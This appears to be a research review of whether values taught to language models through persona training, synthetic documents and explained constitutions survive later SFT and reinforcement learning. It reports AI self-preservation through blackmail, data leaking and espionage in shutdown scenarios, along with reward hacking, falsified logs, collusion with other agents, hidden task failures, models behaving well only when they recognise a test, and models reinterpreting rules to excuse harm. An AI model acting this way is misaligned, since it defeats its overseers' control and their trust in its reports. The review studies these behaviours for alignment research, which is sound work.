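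Researchers could test the persona theory by training several copies of a model on tasks the base model sometimes solves and several on tasks it never solves, then comparing how the copies behave outside those tasks. If the theory fails, it should fail first for the copies trained on tasks the base model never solves. Researchers could also add a prompt that permits a shortcut. If the shortcut then stopped causing wider misconduct, the model had probably been treating it as evidence about the Assistant.

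Reward-seeking could reflect either a change in the whole persona or a new habit. A student who cares only about passing exams is a familiar character, so a model with a rising grader gap may have taken on that character or may only have learned a habit.

### Personas taught in chat

Even a stable character may be much less visible outside chat. Maiya and colleagues finetuned small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to have 11 different personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from a chat response. In May 2026, other researchers also tested ten of these personas in agentic work. Each model worked on a task with simulated tools until it sent an email, and the researchers ran the classifier on the body of that email.

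They scored the classifier by macro-F1. For each persona,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of texts labelled with that persona that really came from it, and *R* is the share of the persona's texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Macro-F1 is the average over the personas. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for chat responses, depending on the model family, but only from 0.29 to 0.55 for emails. Guessing would score about 0.09.

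The persona had not disappeared, since scores on the emails were near chance before persona training, between 0.18 and 0.26 after its first stage, and highest after the full training. The test may also exaggerate the loss. The classifier was trained on chat responses, so it may have missed signs of a persona in emails, and a sarcastic person may write plain emails at work. The researchers didn't ask the models to write emails in ordinary chat, which would have helped to separate the effect of email from that of agentic work.

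These results come from testing the same checkpoints in two settings, so they don't show drift during training. But they suggest why a persona taught in chat may be a poor predictor of the behavior a model learns in agentic RL. If a trait rarely appears when the model uses tools, RL on agentic tasks will have few examples of it to reinforce, and other behavior that earns reward can become usual there. That behavior may also have little effect on chat, so a chat evaluation could show an unchanged persona even though the model had learned to hide failures in agentic tasks. The email test mostly measured manner, though, and honesty may transfer differently.

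Comparisons between checkpoints also need sessions of similar length. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some models' personas drifted substantially even though their weights did not change. Some models drifted strongly and others weakly, among both reasoning and non-reasoning models. *The Assistant Axis* similarly concludes that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona.

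### Loss of range and change of values

RLVR can also affect how well a model plays characters on request. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) first compared released models that were told to play a kindergartener while solving mathematics problems. A grader model judged which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener. It preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, which had been through RLVR, in about 33%, and the rest were ties. These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

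One study trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K with different methods, then tested each copy on harder mathematics problems under 16 assigned personas. It measured stability as the lowest accuracy under any persona divided by the highest, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy. A separate benchmark, PersonaGym, measured how consistently the model stayed in an assigned character.

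| Training | Mean accuracy | Stability across personas | Consistency in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with mixed personas | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

RLVR made accuracy slightly more stable across personas, but it also made role-play slightly worse. SFT damaged role-play much more, which fits the earlier finding that imitation moves a model further. The stability gain didn't always carry over to programming. On easy coding problems, stability fell from 0.741 to 0.721 after RLVR.

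Oh and colleagues explain the loss of role-play as selection among styles. If μ is the probability that a style leads to a correct answer, RLVR with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies that style's probability by a factor proportional to

$$1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu$$

With a very weak penalty, each style ends up with its share of the correct answers, as in the earlier calculation for a fixed problem. Training almost eliminates a style only if that style rarely produces correct answers, as might happen when a model imitates a small child doing advanced mathematics.

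The remedy, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. The model learns to solve problems in many styles instead of only its default one. Its role-play became better than the released model's, with no loss of accuracy. The tests used different personas from those in training.

A weaker ability to play a kindergartener doesn't mean that the Assistant's values have changed. Role-play tests measure the range of characters a model can produce on request, while value drift is a change in the character that appears when nobody requests one. A model could keep its full range while its default character became less honest. A model that plays assigned characters more faithfully might also play malicious ones more faithfully, since the toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona.

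## Do values learned from documents before post-training survive reinforcement learning?

If post-training selects a character that the base model already knows, as Marks and colleagues argue, developers could try to improve the available characters before post-training begins. Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. A base model learns from this text how an AI is likely to behave, and it may behave that way once a developer trains it as an AI assistant. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

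The obvious remedy is to add pretraining or midtraining documents in which AIs behave well. This can limit drift only if the documents change the model's behavior and the change lasts through RL.

### Why early learning might last

Models can act on facts stated in their training documents without having examples to imitate. For instance, if training documents mention that a certain chatbot always replies in German, a model that is told it is that chatbot may reply in German. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. The experiments on reward-seeking relied on a similar effect, since documents about a grader's coding preferences changed how the o3 checkpoints wrote code.

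This kind of learning may also be hard to overwrite, because pretraining supplies most of the data a model sees and covers far more situations than post-training does. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further finetuning quickly erased behaviors from earlier finetuning, while behaviors from pretraining were much more robust. Researchers use the term "alignment elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

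But these are reasons to expect the effects of pretraining as a whole to last. The effects of a small set of extra documents, perhaps 1% of the total, might not last as well.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The models differed mainly in their training data about AI. One was trained on the ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data. Others were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which an AI faced a difficult choice and took either the aligned or the misaligned action. The synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots, explained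 why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The team wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in 2,671 questions. It wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to new scenarios.

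All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included some safety examples. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

| Synthetic documents | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
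| Aligned AIs, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AIs, after midtraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout pretraining and midtraining | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AIs, in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AIs, after midtraining only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The prompts for base models and post-trained models differed slightly, so comparisons within a column are the most reliable.

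The documents about aligned AIs had a large effect, and much of it lasted. The model trained on them throughout led the ordinary model by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 21.7 points afterwards. On the textbook questions, its lead fell from 33.7 points to 19.6. The models trained on aligned documents were slightly less capable, scoring two to four points lower on average across seven benchmarks.

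It is less clear that the effects of earlier documents last longer. When the team added documents about aligned AIs only in midtraining, the base model made very few misaligned choices, but post-training undid much of the gain. That fits the idea that early learning is more durable. However, the model trained on the documents throughout got about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the models trained on them only late got 500 million, so the difference in quantity may explain the result. The gain also lasted better when the documents came after midtraining than when they came during it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if earlier were always better.

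Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary base model's rate of 44.7% may reflect a weak model's confusion more than a bad character. The lower rate after filtering suggests that ordinary writing about AI contributes somewhat. But better post-training might achieve as much as the extra documents. The Allen Institute's own Olmo 3 model of similar size chose the misaligned option on 15.2% of the same questions.

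A reader who commented on an early version of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that the documents worked largely because they resembled the test questions. Another of the team's experiments supports this. The researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include kind AI characters, such as an AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but about 880 million tokens of these stories helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction may simply contain less information about AI conduct per page, because much of it concerns plot and scenery.

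#### Further training on ordinary and harmful data

The early version, from December 2025, also reported strong evidence of elasticity. After further finetuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, models moved back towards the rates they had shown before post-training. In the February 2026 revision, which used newly trained models and about six times as much finetuning data, each model instead kept roughly the rate it had after post-training. It is encouraging that ordinary capabilities training left the benefit of the documents in place, but the new result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

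The documents gave no protection against training on harmful data. When Tice and colleagues finetuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them showed emergent misalignment, including the one that had read about aligned AIs throughout. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behavior. These documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from becoming worse in other ways, but they also failed.

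Tice and colleagues did not test RL with verifiable rewards, so their results can't show whether the effect would survive a modern reasoning run.

### The same documents before a reasoning run

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) addresses that gap. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this step.

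All three copies then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The copies ended with similar scores on science and programming benchmarks, so differences in general ability can't explain the alignment results.

The researchers used three groups of alignment tests, and the effect of the documents weakened as the tests became less like the documents.

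| Test | Similarity to the documents | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | High | Aligned documents best, no documents in between, misaligned documents worst |
| Seven chat evaluations | Lower | Little consistent difference between aligned and misaligned documents |
| Agentic evaluations | Lowest | No significant difference on average |

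On the two-option questions, the gaps between the three copies were smaller than in the earlier study, and all three did much better overall. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. During RL, scores stayed level or fell slightly for the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained without the documents. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs improved and then got worse.

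The seven chat evaluations covered topics including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to sabotage oversight. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a benchmark of hard decisions affecting human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy without documents on all seven evaluations.

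Alignment scores rose during RL on every chat evaluation except blackmail. Additional RL affected the average scores for chat and agentic tests more than the choice of documents did.

The agentic evaluations tested whether the model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best on tests of whether it would collude with another agent or falsify logs, but worst on a test that involved verifying a long document.

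#### Erased, or never learned broadly?

It seems that the model mainly learned how an AI should answer questions like those in the documents, and that this lesson never extended far into conversation or work with tools. This is more likely than RL having erased the values from the documents, because all three groups of tests followed the same RL and the difference on the two-option questions was still there. If RL had removed everything the documents taught, that difference should have disappeared too.

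RL may still have weakened a broader effect. A member of Tice's team replied to the results, noting that the documents helped most in chat early in the RL run. This team member was more optimistic overall than OpenAI, because the difference on the two-option questions had survived heavy RL and both kinds of document had improved some of the agentic scores closest to their subject. The team had created the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, so a better collection might do more. The team member still accepted that descriptions of AI conduct are hard to turn into better conduct in agentic work.

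### The salience hypothesis

Surprisingly, documents about misaligned AIs can improve alignment. OpenAI suggests that documents about aligned and misaligned AIs both make alignment failures more salient to the model. A model that has read thousands of accounts of AIs tempted to deceive people may recognize such a situation more easily, whether or not the AIs in those accounts went on to deceive anyone. It might then need fewer examples in RL to learn the better behavior. The member of Tice's team likewise concluded that most of the effect came from making alignment concepts salient, and little from giving the model a better character.

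The earlier study gives some support to this. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model (26.9% against 34.9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

However, when the models saw those documents only late, they remained about ten points worse than the ordinary model even after post-training. The conduct described in the documents also affected results on OpenAI's two-option questions. Salience therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it could explain much of what happened in chat.

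The hypothesis also doesn't explain where the model would have found lessons about honesty or oversight to learn faster, since OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. Perhaps the model became better at using its reasoning to apply what it had read. OpenAI raises the possibility that the documents instead helped the model recognise tests and so behave better only during them.

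These explanations are harder to separate because the comparison copy received no extra training, rather than training on 340 million tokens about something else. It would help to test a copy trained on documents that discuss alignment problems without describing what any AI chose to do. If salience explains the gains in chat, that copy should improve about as much as the other two. A copy trained on unrelated documents would show how much of the gain came from extra training on any text.

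### A persona from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, investigated whether values last better if a model learns them from the beginning. They chose about 10% of their pretraining documents, split evenly by length between harmful and benign text, and had a language model insert a comment averaging 53 tokens into each. Each comment was a first-person assessment of the text, based on a written constitution, and followed a special token that marked the assistant as the speaker.

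The model therefore learned both what the web is like and what the assistant thinks of it. In Tice's documents, by contrast, a narrator usually describes an AI from the outside.

The researchers compared five models at each of two scales, 1.7 billion weights with 100 billion tokens of pretraining and 3 billion weights with 500 billion tokens. At each scale, one model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both stages. The other two never trained on the comments, and one of these also didn't learn from the harmful documents.

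The first two models learned from the same comments and the same web text, and differed only in when they saw the comments. This is a cleaner test of timing than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the late models also saw fewer documents. All the models then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the persona's style.

At the larger scale, introducing the comments early clearly helped with values. The model trained on the comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution better than the model trained on them only in midtraining. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding the comments only in midtraining did not improve results on these dilemmas. When the researchers ranked the values behind each model's choices, truthfulness and justice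 came first for the models given the comments early, while learning and creativity came first for the others.

The comments made all the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Here, though, midtraining alone worked at least as well as an early start.

Starting early helped more at the larger scale. The lead over midtraining grew from about 4 points to 19 on the dilemmas, and from about 7 to 14 on the hardest questions about the constitution. This is promising, but the two scales differ in both model size and amount of data, and the researchers trained with only one random seed. Results at two scales are not enough to predict what would happen in a frontier model.

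#### What later training removed

The values also depended on the SFT data. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers in the persona's style, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. They call the successful connection between the pretrained persona and the assistant "persona binding".

In another experiment, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had learned values during pretraining cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the ordinary model never cited it. Some of what the assistant expressed therefore came from pretraining.

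To test whether the effects would last, the team trained the finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All of them became worse at following the constitution and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, but the models with an early start remained the best on both measures. Refusals weakened much more. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented both kinds of loss.

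The pattern was similar when the researchers suppressed the direction in the models' internal activity associated with refusal. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed, but the models with an early start kept their lead on values.

Chemistry finetuning is capabilities training, but it is imitation. Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding would survive RL.

### Reinforcement learning when two motives fit the reward

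A smaller experiment compares SFT and RL more directly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a Gemma 4 model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then trained it on the task using only cases where both methods led to the same choice. Afterwards, they tested it on cases where the two conflicted.

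When the model learned the task by SFT, the documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points over a control. When it learned by RL without writing out any reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. RL weakened the documents' effect less in a version that reasoned before answering. In that version, the effect was moderate before RL and declined slightly over 256 training steps.

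RL favored choosing the cheapest crew over following the charter, even though both motives lead to the same correct answer in training, possibly because comparing prices is easier than applying several rules in order. If the model sometimes makes mistakes with the charter, choosing the cheapest crew will earn more reward on average and so become more common. The researchers don't know whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In its written reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

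A few contrary examples can outweigh a large number of documents. After midtraining on 190 million tokens and SFT on 8,192 cases where the charter and cost favored the same crew, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the SFT cases with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In chat, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

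This is less mysterious if we treat training as Bayesian updating, as in the strict version of the persona theory. Suppose each contrary example were only 5% more likely to come from a profit-seeker than from a follower of the charter. The 164 examples together would still multiply the odds of profit-seeking by 1.05<sup>164</sup>, or about 3,000. Capabilities RL could supply similar evidence if its graders occasionally reward cheating.

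The task is artificial, and most of the results come from a single training run per condition. In the RL experiment, the team also added the effect of midtraining to a finished chat model, which developers wouldn't normally do. Still, the experiment shows that a model can remember and endorse a value from its training documents without acting on it.

### Which differences could explain the results?

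The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini | 1.7 and 3 billion weights |
| Kind of document | Accounts of AIs making a choice | The same kind | First-person comments on web text |
| Timing | Throughout, or only late | After pretraining | Throughout, only in midtraining, or both |
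| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | 0.34 billion tokens | About 2.7 billion tokens of comments |
| Later training | SFT and DPO with safety examples | SFT and RLVR without safety training | SFT with safety examples, then chemistry |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat and agentic work | Questions on the constitution, dilemmas and jailbreaks |

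The choice of tests probably explains much of the apparent disagreement. All three groups found lasting effects on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's least encouraging results come from agentic tasks, which the others didn't attempt because their models were too small. The models that did well in the other two studies might have done no better on those tasks.

Timing is another possible explanation, since OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining. Minder and colleagues would predict that documents added this late help little on unfamiliar dilemmas, but Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked fairly well. The two findings are compatible if late documents mostly teach a model to handle situations like the ones they describe, and teaching anything broader requires starting earlier. Tice's questions closely resembled the documents, while the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona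 Pretraining* did not resemble the comments.

Learning values from documents could help larger models more or less than smaller ones. OpenAI's larger model made far fewer misaligned choices to begin with, which left less room for improvement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, however, the benefit of starting early grew with model size. The kind of document may also matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that directly discuss a model's intended values.

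RL's contribution is the hardest to determine. Only OpenAI put its models through a full reasoning training run, and it changed several other things at the same time. Nobody has yet run RLVR on a model that received the documents early in training and compared it with one that received the same documents late.

#### A better starting point for RL

If the reward favors bad conduct, good values at the start of RL might only delay drift. At the rate in the earlier example, where a trait had a constant ten-point advantage, a model that started out making misaligned choices 9% of the time would reach 45% after about 210 updates, and the extended Olmo 3 run had 2,300.

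Values learned from documents are more likely to survive if the documents make some kinds of misconduct so rare that they never occur during RL, which therefore can't reinforce them. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, partly aims for this. It now considers alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production post-training, and regards long capabilities RL as possibly the most important source of misalignment.

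Geodesic has begun training large open models with different combinations of midtraining and SFT, and plans to run agentic RL on them to see which best resist misalignment. It has moved from pretraining to midtraining, partly to work with larger and more capable models. If Minder and colleagues are right about timing, this move could make the documents less effective. Young describes midtraining a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a mode marked by a special token. The aim is to control where any misconduct the model learns later will appear. This could help if RL teaches the model some misconduct despite good earlier training.

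## Does teaching the reasons behind the values make them last?

Developers often teach a model good conduct by training it to imitate examples, such as responses in which an assistant refuses to falsify a record. But several motives could produce the same refusal, and some of them could lead to misconduct in situations the examples don't cover.

Developers can instead train on text that also explains why the conduct is good, either in the assistant's answers or in separate documents about the model's intended values. They hope a model that has learned the reasons will apply them in new situations.

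Teaching a model the reasons behind its values could help those values survive later RL only indirectly, because RL rewards behavior rather than motives. It could make misconduct rarer at the start of RL or limit how far a bad habit spreads.

### The same examples with different explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues tested the effect of explanations. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Before finetuning a model on examples of good conduct, the researchers trained it on generated memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies that discussed the spec.

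The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment that finetuned two identical models on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Before this, one model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. After finetuning, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. For this to work, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value rather than just mention the two together.

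The main safety experiment measured agentic misalignment in scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent this through blackmail, leaking data or espionage. The average rate of misconduct fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written guidelines before it answers, lowered the rates to only 14% and 48%, respectively.

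Deliberative alignment also exposes a model to principles, so that comparison mainly shows the value of the added documents. In a more direct test of reasons, the team found that specs explaining the values behind their rules generalized better than plain lists of rules. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful behavior, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent.

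Li and colleagues caution that they studied only one form of misalignment and did not test the method against stronger training pressure such as RL. Later work also found limits to explanatory documents. The cheese documents linked two things that had little previous connection. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that documents could likewise link reward hacking to particular ethical stances, which models adopted once they learned to hack. But the documents that described hacking as acceptable had to override its existing association with misconduct, and they failed even though the model defended the new belief in debate. Explanations may therefore work less well when they contradict what a model learned in pretraining.

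The effect of explanations may also depend on the examples they contain. Baines and colleagues' invented charter had seven rules, and in one experiment they demonstrated only five of them during finetuning. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing those two rules in action with an equal amount of general description.

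### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test scenario for agentic misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute such behavior mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

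The researchers then finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant resisted honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. For a second dataset, they generated the answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These answers discussed ethics more. In a third dataset, which contained no honeypots, users face ethical dilemmas and the assistant advises them. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to act with less human approval.

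| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset with less than 1/28 of the tokens, though it was far less similar to the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader alignment assessment. A model trained on honeypots can do well on similar tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

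Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results make this plausible but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions also asked for transparency and deference to human decisions, and in a sample answer the assistant records the problem and raises it through proper channels. In the advice data, the most important step was Claude's final rewrite of each answer to better fit Anthropic's principles, and without it misconduct was 19%. That rewrite could have improved the advice as well as the explanation.

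### A test of persistence through harmlessness training

The same team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the values and character it intends Claude to have. Some documents resembled web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and others were stories about an AI's decisions and its reasons for them. Training on a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

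The documents taught facts about the constitution better than chat transcripts with the same content did. But a model can know the constitution without fully adopting it. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

To see whether the improvements would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line.

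| Version | Constitution documents | Finetuning that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic chat and agentic data, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding |
| Documents only | Yes | The same generic data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

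All four then went through RL on a subset of Anthropic's environments that target harmlessness. The team chose these because they seemed most likely to reduce misconduct. During training, the team measured agentic misalignment, knowledge of and adherence to the constitution, and performance on a lightweight version of its automated alignment assessment.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the more aligned versions kept their lead on all three kinds of evaluation, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. The longer account adds that alignment continued to improve during RL. On the constitution tests, however, RL improved factual recall but not alignment scores on open-ended questions.

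This is a different pressure from a long run on mathematics or coding. The reward favored mostly the same conduct as the documents, so its covariance with good conduct in the selection formula was probably positive. RL could still have erased the lead by raising the baseline to the level of the others, but it didn't. The documents apparently added something that this amount of harmlessness training could not replace. This doesn't show that the values would survive a reward that ignores or opposes them. When OpenAI trained a model on documents about fictional AIs and then put it through a reasoning run without safety training, the documents made no significant average difference in agentic work.

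The persistence test also doesn't compare reasons with examples. All three versions that received documents learned explanations, and the baseline received no substitute documents. A version trained only on examples of the same conduct would have shown whether the explanations made the lead last longer.

Kutasov and colleagues also cite the improvement during RL as evidence that capabilities training did not cause Claude 4's misconduct. This evidence is weak, because the run used only harmlessness environments and so included little capabilities training. They are more cautious about environments that encourage reward hacking, and say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk there.

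Evidence from released models is suggestive at best. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests after its full training, but Anthropic had also changed its other safety data, environments and rewards. A 2025 study by Schoen and others tested durability more directly by applying capabilities RL. According to Khursheed and colleagues, it found that the effects of anti-scheming training based on deliberative alignment degraded only slightly.

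### Values after unrelated finetuning

*Alignment midtraining for animals* tests whether a value survives later training that neither rewards nor opposes it. Researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. They tested the models on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations affecting animals. A grader model checked the answers against criteria such as whether they acknowledged evidence of pain.

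| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large initial advantage, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 unrelated examples, and the difference after 5,000 was not statistically significant. The loss is more striking because the documents had supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. However, the question-and-answer model gained 11 points from data that never mentioned animals, so the score depends partly on how well a model answers questions and partly on its values.

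This experiment compares documents with answers more than it compares reasons with examples. The researchers deliberately left moral arguments out of the documents, which presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions naturally consider. The effects of documents with explicit reasons might have lasted longer or faded just as quickly. In a separate experiment, SFT on ordinary data greatly reduced compassion, but RL with a general reward model did not. That fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that SFT changes a model more than RL does.

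The subject of the later training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had learned compassion from about 3,000 documents and finetuned it on 5,000 examples of either general assistance or coding. Before this finetuning, the model scored 60.2% on the English questions in an expanded version of ANIMA. Its score fell to 35.7% after training on general assistance. After training on coding it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the original score.

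One explanation is that questions about animals resemble general requests for help much more than they resemble programming problems, so general finetuning changes the answers to them more than coding data does. This would be good news for developers who add coding data after teaching values. But a model that had only learned to answer more briefly would also lose points under these criteria, since it would mention fewer considerations.

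The results for RL were less reassuring. After short runs with learned reward models, the model trained for general assistance scored 15.4% on compassion across all languages, and the one trained for coding scored 30.3%. The starting model's English and non-English scores combine to roughly 44%, so coding RL apparently reduced compassion too. Both RL models also scored below 30% on a broader test of moral reasoning, where the SFT models had scored just over 50%. The RL may have made their answers worse in general. It also didn't use automatic checks of correctness, so we can infer little about RLVR from these results.

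### The same rules with different reasons

Khursheed and colleagues wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b that shared five rules but differed in the reasons given for them, then applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The first constitution gave no reasons. In the second, the stated reason to follow the rules was that the constitution assigned them. In the third, the researchers derived the other four rules from loyalty to America, for example on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

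The researchers taught models each constitution through documents, SFT and RL. The models learned the different motivations as well as the rules. When asked to explain their preferences, the models gave different reasons: the one with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with the third constitution cited benefits to America.

The team then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b answered 8% of these requests harmfully, and the models taught a constitution answered at most 1.4%. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% and 60%. After 120 steps, they were about the same.

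On the log-odds scale from the earlier selection example, the original model's log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 4.0 over the first 60 steps, while those of the models with constitutions rose by at least 4.7. The models with constitutions reached a lower rate of harmful answers because they had started lower, not because they learned the bad behavior more slowly on this scale. A model trained without the rule against harm was delayed by about as much, so that rule wasn't specifically responsible for the delay.

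Teaching the reasons made little difference. All three constitutions led to similar rates of harmful answers, and all three models learned to argue that the rules didn't apply. One, for example, described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared in the written reasoning for 92% of the three models' harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL.

Li and colleagues found that explaining values made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. Both findings can be right, because Li's team tested models that had no incentive to reinterpret their rules, whereas this RL training rewarded harmful answers and whatever reasoning led to them.

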